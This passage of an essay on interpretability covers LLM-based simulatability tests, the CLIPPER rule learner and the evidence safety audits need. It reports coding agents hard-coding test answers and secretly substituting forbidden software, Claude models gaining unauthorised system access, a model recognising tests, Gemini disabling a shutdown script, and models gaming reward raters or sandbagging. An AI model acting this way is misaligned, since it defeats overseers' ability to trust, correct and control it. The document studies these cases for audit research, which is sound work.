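HingeEBM gets its results from a design that the interpretability score does not penalise. For each input, it first fits a line that can bend at two points. If a clear pattern remains in the errors, it trains a second, more complicated model to correct them. The printed text shows only a plain linear equation and omits the bends and the second model. Its heading is "Ridge Regression", the name of a different method.

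Singh and colleagues give an example in which the true formula is 2x0 + 0.5x1 plus an effect of x2. That effect has a slope of 1.5 when x2 is positive and 0.3 when it is negative. HingeEBM prints

y = 1.97x0 + 0.52x1 + 1.54x2 − 0.12

If x2 is −2 and the other inputs are 0, the printed equation gives −3.2, but the true value is −0.6. The full model's prediction should be near −0.6 if the hidden correction works. Someone who calculates the printed equation correctly will therefore badly mispredict the model's output. HingeEBM can still pass many of the tests because much of the test data is linear, which leaves little to correct.

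At least four of the ten designs that the paper highlights don't print what they use to make predictions. One of them, TeacherStudentRuleSpline, has the highest score in the table. It predicts with a large collection of decision trees but prints a short formula trained to imitate them. The reader's success in simulating the formula therefore doesn't show that it can simulate the model.

The printed summaries are still useful for some purposes. When Singh and colleagues gave four AI agents a library of ten evolved models, the agents' analyses of 13 datasets improved by 8% to 73%, as graded by GPT-4o against the work of human experts. An approximate equation may be enough for an analyst who wants to know roughly how income relates to age, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know what the model will decide in a particular case.

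Some coding agents also cheated more openly, writing the answers to development questions directly into the printed text even though their instructions forbade it. Their designs' scores dropped sharply on the held-out tests, which exposed the cheating but did not expose HingeEBM, whose 71% comes from those same tests.

### Rule sets written by coding models

A coding model can also write the rules themselves, so that the program that makes the predictions is the one a person reads. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, describe a system called CLIPPER that does this. It builds a set of rules one at a time. In each round it picks up to 100 training examples, favouring those that the existing rules handle badly, and asks a language model to write one rule as a few lines of code. It then tests the rule on all the training data.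 If the rule does well enough, CLIPPER keeps it with the weight

½ log((p + ε)/(q + ε))

where p measures how many "yes" examples the rule covers, q measures how many "no" examples it covers, and ε is a small constant. Both counts give more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong.

In a task of predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, one rule covers married people aged 30 or over who have at least a bachelor's degree and work at least 40 hours a week. For this rule p is 0.141, q is 0.016 and ε is 0.002, so its weight is about 1.04. CLIPPER classifies a person without using a language model. It starts from a default score, which is normally negative, adds the weights of all the rules that cover that person, and predicts "yes" if the total is positive.

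With 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER had an average error rate of 22.5% across seven datasets, compared with 23.4% for a conventional search for rules limited to the same samples of 100 examples. When both methods had information from the full training data, the rates fell to 21.7% for CLIPPER and 22.0% for the conventional search. With 2,000 examples, the conventional search was slightly more accurate. CLIPPER's advantage was much larger on short texts such as reviews and spam, where its error rate was 14.8% and the best conventional method's was 21.3%.

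Part of the advantage comes from familiar input names, which help the language model that writes the rules as well as the people who read them. When Kumar and colleagues replaced names such as "age" and "marital status" with meaningless codes, CLIPPER's average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%.

CLIPPER's rule sets are mostly small, with a median of between 4.5 and 13.5 rules depending on the version and the amount of training data. Kumar and colleagues consider this well within the range that people can inspect, but they did not test it on people. Some sets are also very large. One version produced sets of between 1 and 74 rules from 2,000 examples.

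Running such a set by hand takes longer than running a rule list of the same length, because the reader can't stop at the first rule that applies. A set of 13 rules with four conditions each requires up to 52 checks and then a sum, which could take about nine minutes at ten seconds a check. A set of 74 such rules could take 49 minutes. Many rules will fail on their first condition, which saves time, but even the smaller set is more than most people would run in their heads.

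The parts are easier to read, since each rule has a plain meaning and its own weight. CLIPPER keeps only rules with positive weights, so matching another rule never lowers the score. Working out which combinations of rules are enough for a "yes" poses the same problem as the scorecard, with up to 2^13 = 8,192 combinations for 13 rules.

CLIPPER can also write programs that extract values, such as a patient's age or sodium level, from medical notes. The full program for one value is typically about 80 lines long. A programmer could read it, but very few doctors could.

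Readable rules also don't show where they came from. Kumar and colleagues asked several general-purpose coding agents to study the data and write classifiers of their own. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent called Sol installed standard machine-learning software instead. In one of these runs, it trained a decision tree and copied the tree's questions out as if-then rules. The finished code looked just like what the researchers had requested, and they discovered the substitution only from network logs. When they explicitly banned the substitution, Sol's average error on the seven main datasets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. The copied rules are no harder to run or understand, but their origin matters to anyone who wants to know whether the agent reasoned its way to them.

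### Right answers without the explanation

Researchers more often use machine readers for the newer kind of simulatability test, which measures how well an explanation helps a reader predict a model's outputs.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested this method on classifiers that label film reviews, news stories, emotions and the professions of people in short biographies. The classifier was right about half of the chosen test cases and wrong about the other half, so someone who ignores it and always gives the true label scores 50%. But on several datasets, language models that knew only the task and the names of the possible labels scored above 70%. They must have matched more than 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its predictions, presumably because the same texts mislead both.

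Adding explanations usually made little difference. Three of the four language models improved slightly, most clearly on emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. The quality of an explanation seemed to matter less than it should. For a classifier that distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence that someone was not a dentist. Both methods had an average score of 71%. Explicitly telling the language models to simulate the classifier generally made them worse at it.

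Hiding the label names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0", keeps the reader from simply solving the original task, but the researchers showed that it creates another shortcut. They invented an explanation that only reveals which name belongs to which class, and it beat every genuine method. Anyone who ranked explanations by this test would have chosen one that contains no information about how the classifier works.

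These experiments used language models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so more capable models might use explanations more. The results don't prove that the readers ignored what they saw. The researchers recommend testing more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong, adding a deliberately uninformative explanation for comparison, and choosing tasks that a language model can't easily solve from what it already knows.

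A more capable reader has a similar problem. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked GPT-5-mini to predict how three other language models would answer questions about a passage of text. When given a Llama model's step-by-step reasoning on an earlier question about the same passage, GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's exact answer 24 percentage points more often. But the same reasoning also raised its accuracy on the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent model's answers, and the rest from something particular to Llama.

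The tests in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* use invented data and input names like x0, so the reader can't rely on background knowledge. The answer can still leak if it is written into the model's printed text, just as a label can leak if it is written into an explanation.

### The same questions for people and machines

Few studies have given people and language models the same prediction task. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) is one of them. People and language models each saw a yes-or-no question, a language model's answer to it and a follow-up question. They predicted how that model would answer the follow-up, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. The 28 human participants saw answers by GPT-4.

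People predicted the model's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without the explanation and 63.4% with it. That is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be due to chance. Yet their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. For example, one read that the model had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would call police work dangerous.

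The explanations appeared to help the language models much more than they helped people. Averaged over explanations from three models, including GPT-4, a weaker language model improved by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15. The comparison isn't exact, because people saw only a subset of the questions. The language models could also decline to predict, so part of their improvement may come from answering more often. Even on the questions that people had answered, a language model made the same prediction as the human participant only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both kinds of reader. Their figures support this for the language models, but the only clear gain they show for people is in confidence.

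If a language model can reliably answer new questions from a printed model alone, the text must contain the information needed to answer them, and a person with the same text has that information too. But the person may not be able to use it. A language model can refer to every line of a long printout at each step, while a person has to hold the relevant parts in a working memory of about four chunks. A language model's high score on an 80-line program is therefore weak evidence that a person could follow the program.

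Language models also have limits as readers, but different ones from ours. Kumar and colleagues found that showing the coding model 200 or 400 examples at a time instead of 100 made its rules slightly worse, and that it miscounted examples in long tables. Even so, the model could take in far more examples at once than a person could.

The two kinds of reader also need different formats. The best-known current version of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained passed only 49% of the held-out tests in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, well below linear regression. Printed as text, each of its curves becomes a long list of thresholds and values, while a doctor looking at the same curve on a graph would see at once where the risk rises. Slack and colleagues' participants did better with decision trees than with logistic regressions, but GPT-4o scored about the same with a small tree (66%) as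 with linear regression (69%). The tests were too different for an exact comparison, but a ranking of models for machine readers clearly can't replace a ranking for people. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures what humans can interpret, and leave the question to future user studies.

The score also depends on which language model is the reader. When Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4, the score of one method that combines many decision trees fell from 53% to 15%, and TabPFN's fell almost to zero. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text didn't contain the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right, so its scores partly reflected luck. The ranking of the models stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two readers. But anyone who relies on such a score has to trust the language model that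 produced it, which is itself opaque.

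## Which standard a safety audit needs

In a safety audit, someone tries to establish whether a system will cause serious harm in use. How well the auditor has to understand the system depends on what the audit has to show. It may have to establish any of four claims:

- The system computed one particular decision correctly.
- No part of the system encodes something dangerous.
- The system causes a given harm less often than a stated rate.
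- The system has no hidden aim, meaning something it works towards in some situations but doesn't reveal in tests.

A claim about one decision concerns a single run. The other claims are that something is absent or rare, which is usually much harder to show than that it is present.

### Checking one decision

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant, and the applicant suspects a mistake. An auditor can work out the answer from the applicant's data and the model, then compare it with the one on record. Simulatability is enough for this. The auditor doesn't need to know what the model's parts mean, so even the nine-parameter network would pass.

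The auditor can also rerun the model on another computer. This is the only option for large models, because a person who took ten seconds per multiplication would need more than 300 years to run a billion-parameter model once. The auditor has to trust the second computer and needs the exact input and parameters, along with any random numbers the system used. A matching output shows only that the lender applied its model correctly. The pneumonia model would also have passed this check, even though the risks it calculated for asthmatic patients were misleadingly low.

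A person affected by a decision usually needs something different from what a safety auditor needs. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on one such person's case, C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer used the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to ask how the assessment worked.

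The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested it might be enough to say how much different personal data would have changed the result.

The materials that let an auditor simulate a model do not count as an explanation for the customer, who needs the answer to a what-if question. The distinction makes sense because few people in Slack and colleagues' experiment could use such materials to answer a what-if question about a small network. If a firm claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides. This means a court's expert may see the formula even if the customer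 never does.

An accurate explanation of why one loan was refused is very little help in predicting how the model will treat the next applicant. A lender could give every customer a good explanation and still use a model that fails badly in a case that hasn't come up yet.

### Checking every part

To show that no part of a model encodes something dangerous, an auditor has to know what each part encodes. Decomposability is enough for this if the auditor has a complete list of parts, each part's description is accurate and someone reads every description. In a concept bottleneck model, leakage can make the descriptions inaccurate.

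Running the model by hand doesn't help a safety audit, since the auditor gets numbers without learning what they stand for. Even complete knowledge of the model's behaviour would not be enough. A model might refuse every request for instructions on making a weapon and still contain the instructions, which is a risk if someone can get hold of the model and retrain it.

The main difficulty in auditing a large language model is reading everything. Suppose a second language model sorts descriptions of 1.3 million neurons, about as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has, and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones as dangerous. A person would have to check about 65,000 false alarms, which would take about half a working year at a minute each. If the second model also misses 5% of the dangerous neurons, the person will never see those.

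An auditor who finds no dangerous part has still not shown that the system is safe. A neuron that responds to disease names and another that responds to laboratory equipment are both unsurprising in a model trained on biology textbooks. Any danger lies in what the model can do with them together. Leveson makes the same point about accidents like the loss of the Mars lander.

### Showing that harm is rare

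A claim about a rate covers all inputs, but an auditor can often establish it by random sampling, without understanding the model at all.

Testing with random trials becomes impractical when even a very rare harm would be unacceptable. If n random trials produce no harm, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the rate of harm is below 3/n. Showing with that confidence that a model causes a catastrophe less than once in ten years of use would therefore take about thirty years' worth of catastrophe-free trials.

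ARC wants to estimate such rates from a network's structure. Its example is a program that classes an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, all three hold with probability

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case, but about three million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three conditions separately.

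The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. Suppose instead that when the first condition holds, each of the other two holds half the time, independently of each other. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 1/2 × 1/2, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 250 billion times higher than if all three were independent. An auditor who measured each condition on its own could get the same three numbers in both cases. To justify multiplying them, the auditor needs a reason based on the model, and finding that reason is the hard part. ARC calls the example simplistic and expects real networks to have much more complicated structure.

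ARC wants these estimates for training as well as for audits. It starts from a scheme in which one program detects catastrophic outputs, a search looks for inputs that produce them, and training makes the model produce them less often. When catastrophes are rare, random sampling finds almost no examples for this process to use. Better estimates would solve that problem, but they would not help if the model were capable enough to fool the detector, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

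ARC expects the explanation behind an estimate to be in a formal language, and perhaps as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would read it, so no person would have to follow it. An auditor could then have a reliable estimate of the model's behaviour across all inputs without understanding why it is right.

Such a figure can be badly wrong if the explanation is incomplete. ARC describes an estimator that has only a rough argument that a network's average output is 0. The network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would suggest an average of about 1, but the estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of yes-or-no values in each input, because it has no argument that the untested inputs should resemble the tested ones. With n = 20, the estimate is about 0.0001. If an output of 1 meant a catastrophe, an auditor who trusted this estimate would approve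 a model that had failed all 100 tests.

ARC's standard, that an estimate should match sampling, guards against this if the explanation is good enough. An explanation could meet the standard by containing the answer, so ARC splits each input into a context and a remainder. The estimator has to give the average over the remainder for many randomly chosen contexts, which a single stored number can't do. An auditor still needs a way to tell whether an explanation is good enough for the case at hand. Comparing the estimate with samples works for common events, but it can't confirm an estimated probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

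ARC believes that finding an explanation can take no more compute than training the network, which would at most double the total. So far, its methods have matched sampling on simpler problems, such as estimating how many inputs satisfy several randomly chosen linear rules at once.

Any rate also depends on which runs the auditor counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it thought Claude could have got online, a rate of about one in 47,000.

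That search had missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. Neither figure gives the rate in ordinary use, because the tests ran without the safeguards of released models and most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

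### Ruling out a hidden aim

A hidden aim may have no effect in any situation that testers can create. A model could behave well until it sees the factors of a huge number that nobody could factor during testing, or until someone gives it control over something valuable.

A complete global understanding would be enough for a safety audit, because an auditor who knew what the model would do with every input would not have to ask about its aims. An accurate estimate of how often the model misbehaves would not be enough, because even if the model causes harm on only one input in a trillion, an attacker might be able to supply that input, or the model might be able to bring it about.

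Knowing a model's parts helps an auditor confirm an unintended goal more than rule one out. If the auditor finds a part that represents such a goal and shows that it influences the output, that is good evidence that the model has the goal. Finding no such part is much weaker evidence that the model has no unintended goal, because a goal may depend on many parts together, like the light that 20 switches control.

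Auditors also lack an agreed definition of what they are looking for. They could define a dangerous system as one that acts dangerously, but they could only check that by letting it act. Some alignment researchers therefore want definitions of words like "goal" and "belief" that refer to a network's structure, so that an auditor could apply them before anyone uses the system. Satisfactory definitions may not exist.

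### Whether anyone has to understand the whole system

Some of the same researchers think developers should understand the mechanism of any powerful network before deploying it, so they can tell whether it is able to cause human extinction and whether it might try. Their main reason is that developers can't simulate every situation the network will meet, and the first failure could be too serious to learn from. They would accept a check that sometimes returns "don't know". But they would not let an opaque machine-learning system do the check unless someone had already verified that system, which would rule out using today's language models.

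Critics object that nobody understands even a laptop in this way. Probably no one can explain how one starts up, from the software down to every logic gate. Supporters answer that no single person has to, because the companies that make laptops understand them one subsystem at a time. Critics reply that engineers designed laptops as sets of subsystems, whereas someone examining a trained network is more like a nineteenth-century scientist handed a laptop.

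The supporters are right that an audit shouldn't require understanding everything "all at once." That test is close to Lipton's demand that a person contemplate an entire model, which nobody can do for a large system because working memory is limited. An audit team can divide the work, as long as each member's summary of their part includes everything that matters to the others. The critics' reply is still good, because training doesn't divide a model into parts that can be safely summarized this way.

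Cost is another objection. If a network costs $100 million to train and a hundred times as much to understand, the total is about $10 billion, and a company that pays it has to compete with others that don't. Supporters hope to reduce the cost by training networks to be more modular.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also argue that safety requires understanding how the whole system is organised. They criticise what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop separate methods for separate situations. For example, one method shows which features of an input influenced a classification, and another shows a refused applicant what would have led to approval. These answers can be useful, but together they do not show how the system will respond to something new.

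Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not predicted this. A method that highlights the label would show that it mattered, but not why the word outweighed the fruit. Researchers who studied the network itself found neurons that respond both to images of something and to its written name. Those neurons explain the mistake and suggest that other labels would cause similar ones. Kästner and Crook point out that a similar flaw would be dangerous in an airport weapons scanner.

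The CLIP example shows that looking inside a model can reveal which inputs to worry about, as it did for the researchers in the apartment-price experiments. It is weaker evidence that auditors have to understand the whole model, because a few neurons were enough to explain the labels without an understanding of the rest of CLIP.

Kästner and Crook call the understanding they want "holistic", meaning knowledge of how all the working parts of a trained model produce its behaviour. They reserve "global" for methods that describe a whole model in any way, such as a plot of one input's average effect on the output. Such a plot can show very little, as with the hall light with two switches, where it is a flat line.

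They illustrate how to get there with research by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team found that a group of neurons in the first five layers, with about 50,000 parameters, detects curves. The neurons might have been recognising particular curved objects, so the team tested them on artificial images and found that they responded to curves of any colour or fill. One researcher then built a curve detector to the same design, setting its weights by hand, and it responded much like the original.

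The evidence about how the network detects curves is strong, but it doesn't show which photographs the finished classifier will get wrong. Kästner and Crook also accept that such research takes far more time and labour than applying a ready-made method.

Kästner and Crook also appeal to the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of it and to detect anomalies. They think this makes a detailed understanding of the system's overall organisation crucial. That goes further than the text, because an overseer can learn a good deal about capacities and limitations from tests and documentation. Article 13 lends some support to this reading, since it requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and to supply instructions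 that cover accuracy and known risks.

Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output. Showing them the model's parameters may not help. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model's worst prediction less than people who could not.

### Partial understanding for a particular task

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team no longer aims for a complete account of how networks work. The team now chooses a task that stands in for a safety goal, tries the simplest methods first, and judges each method by whether it helps with the task.

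Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports this approach with Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. Researchers identified a pattern in its internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

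The researchers partly corrected a misleading test by subtracting the pattern, even though they didn't understand most of the model. This shows that partial understanding can be useful, but an auditor can't treat 8% as an upper limit, because the model might have behaved worse without any cues that it was being tested.

The DeepMind team explained one of its own examples without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it not to resist, which looked like an aim to keep running. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. This is good evidence about what caused that behaviour,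 but the experiment could not reveal aims that it gave the model no reason to act on.

The team began to insist on tasks after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had measured how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's internal activity, but found it hard to tell how much a better score mattered. Tests on tasks were more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

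Tasks can also give misleading results, as the team acknowledges. A lie detector that only catches models that openly write that they should lie would do well on an easy test but fail against a careful deceiver. The team is also wary of studying very small models, because the results may not carry over to large ones. ARC, by contrast, chose to use very small models in *AlgZoo*.

Some researchers think the pragmatists have given up too much. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be useful for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that methods for looking inside a model require extra resources, yet pragmatists compare them with outside tests that don't. As a result, the methods that survive are the ones that improve a score, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The team does not want ambitious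 research to stop, but thinks the next researcher to choose a project should usually choose a pragmatic one.

Both sides are partly right, because finding a problem and ruling one out take different amounts of understanding. In the summary of an interview recorded in July 2025, Wiblin reports that Nanda hopes detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be enough when combined with other techniques. Suppose this means that 90% of concepts are detectable, and that a detector has a 90% chance of catching each use of one. If a model uses a detectable concept five times, and the misses are independent, the detector has a one in 100,000 chance of missing all five. If the concept is among the other 10%, the detector will miss it however often the model uses it.

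### What audits have relied on

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic tested whether four teams of auditors could discover a goal that researchers had trained into a model. The model tried to do whatever it believed would score well with the systems that rate answers during training, including exploiting their mistakes. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered this, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

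The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data, unusual prompts and sparse autoencoders. They needed clues rather than an account of the whole network, as did the auditor in Shone and Dunlap's 2026 study.

Exercises like these also help auditors interpret a search that finds nothing. Suppose auditors initially put the chance that a model has a hidden aim at 10%, and would find such an aim three times out of four. After a search that finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.7%. But four teams working on one model can't establish the success rate, and an aim that arises by accident may be harder to find than one planted on purpose.

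For models in use, developers have combined many kinds of evidence. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report and a later one on Claude Opus 4.6. For the later review, METR (2026) drew on Anthropic's documents, outside research and its own estimate of how long a software task the model could complete. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

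Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case into separate claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in their behaviour generally without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic supports the second claim with its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training processes, the specific way it trained these models, and an assessment of their behaviour and alignment. None of this evidence requires knowing how the whole network works.

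Anthropic says each argument on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", which is weaker than its conclusion. Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each miss 40% of misaligned models. If the misses are independent, only 6.4% of such models pass all three. If the same 40% pass every check because they recognise tests, then 40% pass all three. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

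Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October, three METR researchers examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

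Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. They did not run their own investigation, which might have found a hidden aim.

Limited capability is a sensible basis for an audit, because a system that can't cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its aims are. Auditors can test capability without understanding the network, although they have to consider whether the model is deliberately underperforming. But the argument weakens as models become more capable. Once it fails, auditors will need the evidence about aims that Jurkovic and colleagues found inadequate.

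Even a complete record of a model's actions can leave its aims in doubt. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Nathan Calvin's criticism about the incidents in which Claude gained access to real systems. Anthropic had told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later backed away from that claim. The misconfiguration explains how the models got online, but not what they were trying to do there.

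The table compares the four audit claims with the three standards, and adds what auditors can use when nobody understands the model well enough.

| Audit claim | Simulatability | Decomposability | Global understanding | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision was computed correctly | Enough, with the exact input and model | Not needed, though it can help explain the decision | More than the auditor needs | Rerunning the model on another computer |
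| No part encodes something dangerous | Little help | Enough, if the list of parts is complete and the descriptions are accurate | Not enough, because a part may hold something that never shows in the output | Descriptions that a language model has sorted, with some errors |
| Harm is rarer than a stated rate | Little help, since each run gives one case | Helps an auditor find structure that justifies an estimate | Enough, and a reliable average will do | Random sampling, unless the rate is very low |
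| The system has no hidden aim | Little help | Helps an auditor find an aim, but can't rule one out | Enough only if it covers every input; an average won't do | Searches for aims, tests of behaviour and evidence of limited capability |
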